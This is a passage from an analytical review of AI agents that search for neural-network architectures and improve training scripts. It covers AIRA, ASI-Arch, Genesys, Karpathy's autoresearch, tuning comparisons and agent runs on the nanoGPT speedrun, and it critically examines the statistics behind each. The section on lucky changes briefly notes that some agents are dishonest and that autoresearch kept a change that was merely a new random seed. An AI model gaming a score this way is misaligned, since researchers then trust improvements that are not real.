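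It is also unclear how much the agents' reasoning contributed to the search. With 2,300 random draws, there is a 99 percent chance of including a design from the top 0.2 percent of the space. To judge the search method, Pepe and colleagues compare their designs with those from *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Meta search for mixtures of layer types that involved some of the same researchers. The podcast describes the earlier search as Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial. The agents' designs beat the earlier ones, which suggests that agents are a better search strategy than that program, but a comparison with random search with the same amount of compute would be a cleaner test.

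### What "scales faster" measures

Pepe and colleagues report that AIRAformer-C "scales 54% faster" than Llama 3.2, meaning that its loss falls more steeply as training compute grows. According to the podcast, the researchers trained each architecture at three sizes under five compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. The percentage compares the slopes of the lines through these best points for the two architectures. It does not measure how fast the network runs or how much better its predictions are.

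If the lines have the form that fitted the Primer experiments, l = a · c^(−k), the slope is the exponent k. Primer's curve had the same k as the ordinary transformer's, so it saved the same fraction of compute at every budget. AIRAformer-C would have a k 1.54 times as large as Llama's, so its saving in compute would grow with the budget. A tenfold increase in compute for AIRAformer-C would lower its loss by the same proportion as a 35-fold (10^1.54) increase for Llama, and a hundredfold increase would match a 1,200-fold increase. *AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design* (2026), a research note on the paper, suggests that Llama would need roughly 1.5 times as much compute to keep up at the frontier, but a steeper slope does not give a fixed saving.

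That is a reason to doubt that the line holds far beyond the sizes tested, rather than to expect enormous savings. The slope was estimated from only three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. A slope can also be steep because an architecture performs poorly at small sizes and so has more room to improve. The reported accuracy gains and slopes also come from different designs, the D models and the C models respectively. AIRAhybrid-C's slope was 23 percent steeper than that of Nemotron-2, an Nvidia hybrid, and 37 percent steeper than that of Composer's best hybrid.

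A search that picks the architecture with the lowest loss in small proxy runs does not select for good scaling, so its winner may or may not scale well. AIRAformer-C's slope was 71 percent steeper than that of Composer's best transformer but only 54 percent steeper than Llama's. Composer's best transformer therefore had a slope about 10 percent shallower than that of Llama, a human design.

### AIRA-Design

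AIRA-Design gave twenty agents the harder job of writing code. One task was the Long Range Arena, which tests whether a network can connect distant parts of a long input. The agents' designs came within 2.3 percent of the best human result on matching documents and within 2.6 percent on classifying text. In a separate task, an agent improved a short training script and beat the best published score.

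According to the podcast, the agents needed repeated attempts to succeed. When the researchers gave eight language models a single try at each of six tasks, and repeated this twenty times, none of the 960 submissions worked. The successful agents could run their code, read the errors and revise it. Their attention mechanisms were mostly combinations of published ones, such as attention restricted to nearby tokens, or attention combined with convolution. Pepe and colleagues acknowledged that these were competent engineering, not fundamentally new contributions.

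Giving the agents more freedom did not reliably help. On the Long Range Arena, seven of twelve did worse when they could also adjust the hyperparameters than when people kept these fixed. This counts somewhat against the idea that a language model makes an unlimited search space manageable.

### ASI-Arch and its "AlphaGo moment"

Ten months before AIRA, a team mostly from Shanghai made a bolder claim in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The paper compared its designs to Move 37, the move that surprised human experts when DeepMind's Go program played it in 2016. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the revised version a plainer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, and counted 105 successful designs instead of 106.

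The ASI-Arch system looks for better forms of linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the others, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the text's length. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network of this kind. One language-model agent proposes a change and writes the code, a second trains the network and fixes errors, and a third compares the results with those of similar designs and records what seems to have helped. The first agent also receives relevant entries from a knowledge base that summarises about 100 papers.

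Each design gets a score with three equal parts: its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of its novelty, efficiency and elegance. The system rejects any design whose training loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably means the network has access to the tokens it should be predicting. The first two parts of the score level off for large improvements. After about 900 experiments, most of the leading designs had similar scores on both, so the language model's rating had more effect on their ranking.

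ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what they call state-of-the-art results at that size. They chose five to train at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

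The table gives average accuracy at the largest size. The search had used the first eight benchmarks to choose designs, and the other six were new.

| Architecture | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09% | 44.28% |
| Mamba2 | 56.47% | 44.61% |
| ASI-Arch, best design | 57.28% | 44.99% |
| ASI-Arch, average of five | 56.53% | 45.03% |

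Across all fourteen benchmarks, the best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points. Xu and colleagues point out that this is nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a leading human design. The gain is still small, and most of it came from benchmarks that had guided the search. The best design led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those and by only 0.25 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the designs had not merely adapted to the benchmarks, but the drop suggests that they had partly done so.

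A difference of this size is weak evidence that one network is better than another, as Gated DeltaNet shows. Its human designers introduced it as an improvement on DeltaNet, and it got the higher quality mark under ASI-Arch's own scoring rules, yet here it scored 0.58 points lower overall than DeltaNet. The main results give one score per network, with no estimate of how much that score would change in a second training run. Xu and colleagues did repeat the search, in two shorter runs of 120 results each with a newer language model, and both improved in a similar way. These runs show that the search process is repeatable, but not that the winning network would keep its lead if the networks were trained again.

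The new designs also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training and used 42 to 99 percent more memory. All the networks were trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have processed between a fifth and a half more text in the time the agents' designs took to train. A comparison at equal training time might have removed much of the new designs' advantage. Primer's search had avoided this problem by giving every candidate a fixed amount of training time.

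Xu and colleagues also found that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and concluded that more compute reliably brings more breakthroughs. But a count of designs that pass a fixed mark is a poor measure of progress. Three quarters of the small networks had beaten DeltaNet, so a system that kept producing minor variations of equal quality would also show linear growth. The fourth premise, that gains continue after the search has found the easy ones, requires the best design to keep improving at a useful rate. The average loss and accuracy of the top 50 small networks did continue to improve, which is more relevant evidence.

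Most of the ideas were already known. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of each component, and it traced 52 percent to the human papers and 38 percent to ASI-Arch's own experiments, and classed the other 10 percent as original. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments was higher, at 45 percent, and the original share was lower, at 7 percent. The best designs relied mainly on gates and convolutions, which the Evolved Transformer and Primer had also used. General rules drawn from these designs also improved three other families of network at 340 million parameters, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

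People may not need to compile the knowledge base. In a short search, the best score was slightly higher when GPT-5.5 compiled it (2.55) than when the researchers did (2.52).

### Genesys at 350 million parameters

Genesys started from a wider range of human designs: the transformer and four alternatives, including Mamba2. Its agents usually replaced one part of an earlier design, sometimes combined parts of two, and occasionally designed from scratch. To save compute, Cheng and colleagues trained about a thousand designs at 14 million parameters and fewer at each larger size, down to five at 350 million. In all, 1,062 designs completed at least one training run.

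At 350 million parameters, with 50 billion training tokens, at least one of the five new designs beat all the human ones on six of nine benchmarks. At 125 million, the new designs beat or matched them on seven of nine. No single design did this. At the larger size, the six wins were spread across all five new networks, so each had only one or two. The best new design averaged 61.81 percent and the ordinary transformer 61.78. Cheng and colleagues report one score per network, and a difference of 0.03 points is far too small to count as a win. The other four new designs averaged between 59.05 and 60.61, below the human-designed transformer, Mamba2 and RWKV.

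Genesys's results are less impressive than ASI-Arch's, but its test was harder in one respect. ASI-Arch compared its networks with other forms of linear attention, while Genesys also compared its designs with the ordinary transformer, which people have refined for years. The population's average score rose by 7.1 points over a thousand designs but seemed to be levelling off by the end. Much of the search seems to have gone into catching up with the best design it started from.

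### Search spaces drawn by a language model

A language model can quickly propose sensible designs, but it does not test combinations systematically. A conventional search does, but somebody has to define the combinations first. In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues used a language model to propose designs and a conventional search to test combinations.

An agent first proposes whole networks for a task, sees how they perform in short training runs, and continues until it stops finding better ones. A second agent takes the best network and divides it into as many as 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts. For example, one slot might hold a stage of the network, and each alternative might use a different kind of convolution. An AmoebaNet-style evolutionary search then looks for the best combination of parts while the overall plan stays fixed. The search can also multiply the learning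 rate by a factor between a quarter and four, because a changed network may need a different rate.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, using only networks small enough to train on one GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory. It beat the published results on 11 of them, including results from networks designed by specialists. For seven of the tasks, the researchers told the language model only the shape of the data and how answers would be scored, and it identified the subject of only one. Average error on those seven was 13.1 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for the best conventional search on each task, although conventional searches did better on four of them.

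The language model contributed more than the conventional search that followed. Its best network already beat the published results on 10 tasks before the search began. The search then reduced the error on most tasks but made no improvement on two. On a task involving images projected onto a sphere, the error fell from 45.1 to 38.7 percent. These results come from one run per task, though Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with nine more random seeds. Further tests on those six showed that the gains came mainly from the architecture rather than from the training settings the agent chose. Weaker language models also designed good networks but sometimes failed to produce a usable set of slots.

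For small networks on specialised data, this largely addresses the complaint that people must design a new search space for each task. Published designs for such data have had less attention than those for photographs or text.

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a search space nor a starting design. It keeps a family tree of every network it has tried and chooses which branch to extend by the average score of the branch's best few descendants. A branch that produces several good networks gets more trials than one with a single lucky result, and a few failures do not lower its score. Over repeated runs, the system's networks had an average error of 2.05 percent on CIFAR-10 (spread 0.06) and 15.09 percent on CIFAR-100 (spread 0.22). They also beat the competitors listed in the paper on six medical-image tasks.

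The CIFAR-10 figure is better than those of the cell searches, but in 2019 Yang and colleagues trained a random design from the DARTS space with their fullest recipe and reached an error of 1.85 percent. The two figures are hard to compare because the training recipes differ.

### Changing a network while it trains

All these systems decide on an architecture and then train it. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?*, from the company doubleAI (November 2026), instead describes an agent that adds layers to a network during training. The agent looks for what the network is failing to learn and writes small programs that become the new layers. Ordinary training then adjusts the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each program. The agent may also change the data, the training objective and the optimizer.

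The agent developed a measurement to find where a new layer might help. doubleAI calls it the phantom gradient, and it indicates useful computations that the network cannot yet perform. The company also compared layers added during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing matters. A conventional search could not discover this effect because it trains each candidate with a fixed architecture.

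The clearest result is on CLRS-Text, a set of exercises in classical algorithms such as sorting. An ordinary transformer learned to handle the input sizes in its training data but failed on sizes in between, even with twice as much training. The new layers raised accuracy on those sizes from 33 to 79 percent. That gain is much larger than any in language modelling, but the task suits the method unusually well because an algorithm is already a short program that works for every size. An agent that can write one into the network removes much of what the network had to learn. doubleAI itself notes that nobody can write out in code the countless statistical patterns in a large body of text.

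In a second result, closer to general use, the released Chinese language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself, adding a layer that reads its own internal signals. Its accuracy on the 2026 problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64 to 71 percent. These competitions have only a few dozen problems, so the gain amounts to a few more correct answers. doubleAI calls the findings early signs, and its summary doesn't include the variation across repeated runs for either result or the size of the network in the algorithm test.

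### Architectures in released models

AIRA gives some support to the third premise, that designs that win in proxy runs also win at full size, because patterns chosen in tiny networks still beat Llama 3.2 when used in networks hundreds of times larger. Genesys gives less support, because four of its five finalists fell behind the transformer at 350 million parameters. None of these searches tested a new design near the scale of a leading model, so the strongest evidence would be a developer adopting one for an expensive training run.

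No leading released model is known to use an architecture that an agent found. *AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design* summarises the machine-learning researcher Raschka's May 2026 survey of open models. The survey covers Google's Gemma 4, in which some layers share stored keys and values; Laguna XS.2, which uses different amounts of attention in different layers; ZAYA1-8B, which runs attention on compressed data; and DeepSeek V4. The summary describes every change in the survey as hand-designed and reports that independent teams had arrived at similar ideas.

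Those changes mostly make a model more efficient to run. For example, keys and values take up more memory as a conversation gets longer, so sharing them lets the same chip handle more text. But AIRA-Compose and Genesys ranked their candidates by prediction quality, and in ASI-Arch efficiency was only part of the score given by a language model. This may be one reason developers have not adopted the results. A search could include memory and speed in the score, as TuNAS did with its time limit, but measuring them properly requires software tuned to a particular chip. Genesys could not easily use such software, which Cheng and colleagues name as a limitation.

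The lack of an adopted design is only weak evidence that agents can't produce one. AIRA appeared in the same month as Raschka's survey, and a developer needs time to test a new architecture before risking a large training run on it. The leading American companies also keep their architectures secret, so Epoch AI, a research group, had to infer basic features of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from how long they took to respond. As prompts got longer, GPT-5.6's response time curved upwards while Claude's grew almost in a straight line, which suggests that full attention accounts for much less of Claude's work on long prompts. These timings can show that two companies made different design choices, but not whether a person or an agent proposed them.

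## An agent that edits a training script: autoresearch

The architecture-designing agents of 2025 and 2026 mostly ran inside elaborate systems. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a much simpler system that needs only a single GPU. It gives a language-model agent a small but complete program for training a language model and leaves it to experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026).

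The program has three main files. One prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not touch it. The second is the training script, which contains the architecture, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third holds instructions in plain English, written by a person. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. Read the current script and the results so far.
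2. Make a change to the script.
3. Train a new model for five minutes.
4. Measure its error on held-out text.
5. Keep the change if the error is the lowest yet, and otherwise restore the previous script.

The error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means the model gives the correct next byte a probability of about one half on average. Each run takes five minutes, so the agent completes about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

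Autoresearch is close to AmoebaNet's evolution with a population of one, except that a language model proposes the changes. Like Primer's search, it fixes the training time instead of the number of steps. Karpathy notes the drawback that the agent finds the best model for one GPU and one time limit, and people with different hardware cannot compare their scores.

### The two-day run

According to VentureBeat, 126 experiments in one overnight run reduced the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then ran a private version for two days on nanochat, his own code for training small language models, which he believed was already well tuned. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped.

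The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but the real test was whether its changes helped a 24-layer one. The nanochat *Leaderboard* records how long a 24-layer model must train on eight GPUs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. With the agent's changes, that time fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Schmid, in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, lists what the agent had found:

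- The script rescaled attention's queries and keys to a standard length but had no multiplier to sharpen the result, so attention spread too evenly over the text.
- One set of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularisation.
- Some layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and the limit was too tight.
- AdamW's averaging constants, the schedule for weight decay (the pull towards zero) and the starting weights were all poorly chosen.

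These are repairs to a known design. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had missed them himself, but that they were not yet novel or ground-breaking research.

The changes carried over to the larger model, at least as a bundle. Five runs of the new version averaged 0.2690 on the GPT-2 tests, higher than the best of seven runs of the old version (0.2677), even though the new version trained on about 8 percent less text. Settings don't always transfer between model sizes, though. A month earlier, Karpathy had saved 5 percent of the training time by doubling the batch size, because the old value suited a 12-layer model but was too small for a 26-layer one. A 24-layer model of this kind is also still tiny and costs under $50 to train.

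The previous record on the leaderboard cut the time by 27 percent, a larger gain than the 11 percent. It came from switching to a different collection of training text, which a nanochat user had suggested. The agent could not have made that change in the public version of autoresearch, because the data is set in the file it may not edit.

### Tuning or research?

Many readers thought Karpathy had reinvented hyperparameter tuning. In an online discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), Karpathy called this view short-sighted, since the agent learns as it goes and can rewrite any of the code. But he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning", and said he had briefly considered the name "autotune". One critic replied that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the changes much faster.

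Karpathy's best counterexample was a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, modded-nanogpt. The agent did more tuning, but it also wrote new architectural features, including an extra gate and a new skip connection, some of which helped. So the agent can change architectures, at least when a person tells it where to look for ideas.

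*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) measured how much architecture changes contribute by comparing agents that could edit everything with agents that could change only the training configuration. Each search ran about a hundred five-minute experiments on a model with 8.6 million parameters.

On English text, the starting script scored 1.153 bits per byte. Agents limited to tuning lowered this to 1.147 and unrestricted agents lowered it to 1.123, so architecture changes supplied 81 percent of the gain. On strings of characters that describe molecules, the agents limited to tuning did better, reaching 0.581 against 0.586 for the unrestricted ones. The default architecture was probably good enough for such short, regular strings, so time spent changing it was wasted. On proteins, the differences were too small to interpret.

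The text result is good evidence that these agents do more than tune numbers, although it rests on only three to five searches of each kind. It doesn't show that the agent's reasoning was responsible, because Wijaya also tried random architectures with the training settings unchanged, and the agent's lead over them on text was not statistically significant.

The useful changes were again known techniques. Agents replaced the squared ReLU in Karpathy's script, which came from Primer, with gated blocks such as SwiGLU, and made attention heads share keys and values. Wijaya reports that all 41 of the agents' innovations transferred between text, molecules and proteins with less than 1 percent loss. This test is lenient because on proteins all the methods finished within 0.3 percent of one another.

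### 10,469 experiments on dashcam videos

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) claims to settle the question with a much larger study. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched for a network that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. The system completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on 16 H100 GPUs. The agents mostly filled in a configuration instead of rewriting a script. They chose among six backbones (large networks, already trained by others, that turn each frame into numbers), five encoders that combine the frames over time, and various losses and training settings.

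Li's main result is that architecture explains 94 percent of the variance in performance and hyperparameters only 6 percent. The statistic is

η² = variation between architectures / total variation

and it does not measure where the gains came from. Suppose an agent tries two backbones fifty times each. One scores about 0.55 and the other about 0.90, and hyperparameters move each score by about 0.02. Architecture then explains 99 percent of the variance. It would do so even if the agent had known from the start which backbone was better and had made all its later progress by tuning.

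The 94 percent also depends on how often the agents tried each design. With ten experiments for every combination of backbone and encoder, the share fell to 50 percent. Among experiments that used the best backbone, a video model called V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 percent. So the architectural decision that mattered was mostly the choice of a network that other people had designed and trained, which is useful but far from inventing an architecture.

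Li also compared the agents with random search and TPE, a standard Bayesian tuning program. The scores are average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every collision above every harmless clip.

| Search | Best of first 50 | Best of first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they worked | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Random designs, trained from scratch | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| Agents' designs, in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 |
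| Agents' designs, chosen by TPE | 0.987 | 0.991 |

The agents beat random designs, but they had a head start. Li counts only experiments run after the last major bug fix, by which time the agents had seen thousands of results, while random search began with none. The methods in the last two rows had an advantage over the agents, since they could draw early on designs that the agents proposed only late in the project. Li never ran TPE from scratch, so the study cannot show that agents beat Bayesian search, although Li writes in the abstract that they found better regions than "random or Bayesian baselines".

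The scores are hard to trust. Li gives the best design's score as 0.9245, but every search in the table scored higher, so the two sets of figures apparently measure different things. The software was also faulty for most of the project. It scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data and silently ignored the agents' choice of loss function and of one layer type. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 in jumps that coincided with bug fixes made by people. The agents fixed 52 of 64 crashes at the first attempt, but these bugs didn't cause crashes.

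### Agents against classical tuning

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that Karpathy's critics wanted. They took 14 settings from the autoresearch script, including the number of layers, and set a range for each. Classical programs and some of the agents could change only these settings, while other agents could rewrite the whole script. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of training on one GPU per run. The starting script scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

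| Method | Could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | whole script | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | whole script | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

The best agent effectively tied with TPE, although Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even it falls short of classical tuning. The gap is 0.0002, and each method's own results varied by about ten times that much. A tie is still disappointing for the agent, which could rewrite anything and whose thinking time did not count towards the 24 hours. TPE used no knowledge of neural networks beyond a list of settings and ranges that people had supplied.

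With the smaller Qwen model, the agent did worse than random search when it could only choose settings, and much better when it could edit code. Language models seem poor at keeping track of earlier trials, which tuning requires. Two other methods that relied on Qwen had a record of every earlier failure and still ran out of memory in 48 and 61 percent of their trials, compared with 56 percent for random search and 11 percent for TPE.

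The winning method combined both approaches. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution towards those that have worked. On 30 percent of trials, a language model was given the distribution and could replace CMA-ES's suggestion. In one case it changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. The score worsened to 0.9902 when the language model Qwen was in charge of 80 percent of trials.

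In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues at Meta (2026) instead put the agent in charge and gave it a Bayesian optimiser as a tool. The agent can accept the optimiser's suggestion, override it, or narrow the range of the search. Without prior knowledge of the problem, the agent only matched standard Bayesian optimisation, but it did better when given hints in plain English, and it also beat the CMA-ES hybrid. The agent therefore helps mainly by using knowledge that a classical program cannot read.

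### A proof of convergence

Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, add reinforcement learning to Karpathy's loop, so that the agent's own weights change after each experiment. They write that it "provably converges" to the lowest error it can reach and, if so, a laboratory could leave it running.

The proof is short. Let B be the best score so far. After each experiment,

new B = min(old B, latest score)

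so B never rises. It also cannot fall below zero, and a sequence that never rises and has a floor must settle at some value. This is true of any program that remembers its best result, including one that edits the script at random.

The error can settle at a value above the lowest one possible. To show that it reaches the lowest, Jain and colleagues assume that every experiment is an independent draw with at least some fixed chance of improving on the record. But the system is supposed to learn from earlier experiments, so its experiments shouldn't be independent. A fixed chance of improvement is also not enough, because the improvements can shrink. If they are 0.01, then 0.005, then 0.0025 and so on, they never add up to more than 0.02, however much lower the error could go.

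A stronger assumption would work, namely that each experiment has a fixed chance p of scoring very close to the best possible. But that gives only the ordinary guarantee for random search, and success can take a very long time. If p is one in a million, a 95 percent chance of success takes about three million experiments, or 28 years of five-minute runs on one GPU.

The experiments add little support. Jain and colleagues report that the error fell from 2.847 to 2.681 after one night and to 2.608 after a week. Ferreira and colleagues' starting script scored 0.991 on what is nominally the same task, so the units probably differ. Jain and colleagues also say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic does not release. Taken at face value, their figures show diminishing returns, with the first 101 experiments lowering the error by 0.166 and the next 2,046 lowering it by 0.073.

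### Lucky changes

The proof also assumes that every score is exact. In practice, two runs of the same script give slightly different scores, so an agent that keeps whatever scores best will sometimes keep a change that scored well by chance.

Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.001, and an agent tries 700 changes that have no effect at all. Every score is then a draw from the same distribution. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original script's score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of changes the agent keeps is

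1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The log would show six improvements and an error about 0.003 lower, although the script was no better. This could happen even with an honest agent, and dishonesty is a separate problem with some agents. One change that autoresearch has kept is a new random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance events in a run.

Lucky scores also lead the agent to reject good changes. If the script's true average is 0.980 but its record is 0.977, a change that improves the average to 0.979 has only about a 2 percent chance of beating the record in a single run.

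The remedy is to rerun the old and new scripts with new seeds. With four runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.0007. If the agent keeps a change only when the new average is better by at least 0.0014, a useless change passes about 2 percent of the time, and the expected number of false improvements falls from six to about 0.1. A real gain of 0.003 still passes 99 percent of the time, but a real gain of 0.001 usually fails. The average must exclude the original lucky score, and each check takes forty minutes of GPU time instead of five. Prime Intellect, a company that ran a longer contest on the same kind of task, also found it hard to tell improvements from seed noise and repeated most of its runs at least three times.

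Luck cannot explain most of what autoresearch found. On the same assumption about noise, luck would account for about a tenth of the improvement in the 126-experiment run. The five repeated runs at 24 layers are stronger evidence, though they tested the 20 changes together, so a few of the changes may do nothing.

New seeds don't help when the wrong design consistently scores better after five minutes of training. Wijaya trained 20 random architectures on the molecule strings for five minutes and again for two hours, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.54.

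## Agents against the human record on one training task

Autoresearch shows that an agent can improve a training script, but not how long people would have needed to make the same progress. A public contest on a similar task allows that comparison, because dozens of people have spent two years lowering its record. The contest also tests the fourth premise, that gains continue after the search has found the easy ones.

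### The nanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the nanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, a perplexity of about 27. The contest began in May 2024 with a script that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes. The rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough repeated runs to show that an entry's average loss meets the target, and otherwise allow almost anything.

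By March 2026, contestants had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

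In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated the labour behind each record from interviews and a language model's analysis of the code. An imported change took about 2 hours for each 1 percent of speedup, and an invented one took about eight times as long. A 1 percent gain cost roughly $200 of labour in the early records and about $2,500 from January 2025 on, once contestants had used up most of the known techniques. That cost then stayed level while the training time halved. These figures are very uncertain, but if they are right, research productivity held steady for more than a year, whereas it fell in Bloom and colleagues' history of Moore's law.

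The record has also started falling again after it seemed to reach a limit. It stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20 percent in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents noticed that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to a random sample of recent human contributions.

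### Muon

Contest host Keller Jordan and other researchers introduced the one early invention, an optimizer called Muon, in October 2024. It has had more influence than anything else to come out of the speedrun.

AdamW and Lion adjust each weight separately, while Muon works on a layer's whole grid of weights. Muon's running average of recent gradients forms a grid of proposed corrections. This grid is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary training step mostly follows them. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so the network also learns from the weak patterns. Lion does something similar for single weights by keeping only the sign of each correction.

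Computing the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a method called Newton–Schulz, which needs only multiplication and addition. It shrinks the grid X until no strength exceeds 1, then repeats a formula such as

X ← 2X − 1.5(XXᵀ)X + 0.5(XXᵀ)²X

This turns every strength s into 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵ and leaves the patterns unchanged. Over five applications, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00, while a strength of 1 stays at 1.

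*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Muon cut the speedrun's time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters), GLM-4.5 (355 billion) and Arcee's Trinity (400 billion), and the machine-learning library PyTorch now includes it. This is strong evidence for the third premise, because a method tested on a tiny model worked on one about 8,000 times larger. But a person chose what to test, and no agent's contribution to the speedrun is known to have spread in the same way.

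### Eighteen models on the optimizer track

A newer track of the contest fixes the data and the architecture. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and a few hyperparameters, and the winner reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps. Slower steps therefore don't count against an optimizer. Elie Bakouch of Prime Intellect considers this track closer to research than the main one, because contestants look for the best method however long it takes to run (Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*).

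In August 2026 Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on this track. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agent started with a rulebook, a tuned training script that used Muon, and information that a better method existed. To claim a record, it had to train its recipe eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that a recipe would clear by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

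Under this test the starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry in the contest stood at 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 came closest, with 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and 811 experiments. Its share of the gap was

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The table gives a selection of the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days | Experiments | Gap closed |
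|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | not listed | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 427 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 509 | 33.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 213 | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 185 | 8.1% |
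| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 187 | 7.2% |

The last column does not rank the models fairly, because some runs lasted much longer than others. After one day, Opus 5 was 35 steps behind Fable 5, less than the 54 steps by which two runs of the same model typically differ at that point. The results are also best cases, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

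The 81.7 percent also depends on the two end points, the starting script and the human entry. The contest had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, so the stricter test added 40 steps. If it added 40 to the human entry too, the gap would be 650 steps and Fable 5 would have closed 87 percent of it. The human entry was also still an open proposal, not yet merged into the contest's code.

Fable 5 reduced the step count faster than the contestants did. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the best public record was 3,225 steps around the end of April, when Prime Intellect began an earlier experiment. Contestants took more than three months to lower it to 2,600, a reduction of 625 steps, while Fable 5 removed 564 steps in under nine days. Some of the contestants' progress may also have come from agents, since Opus 4.7 briefly held the record in May.

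### What the agents changed and what they knew

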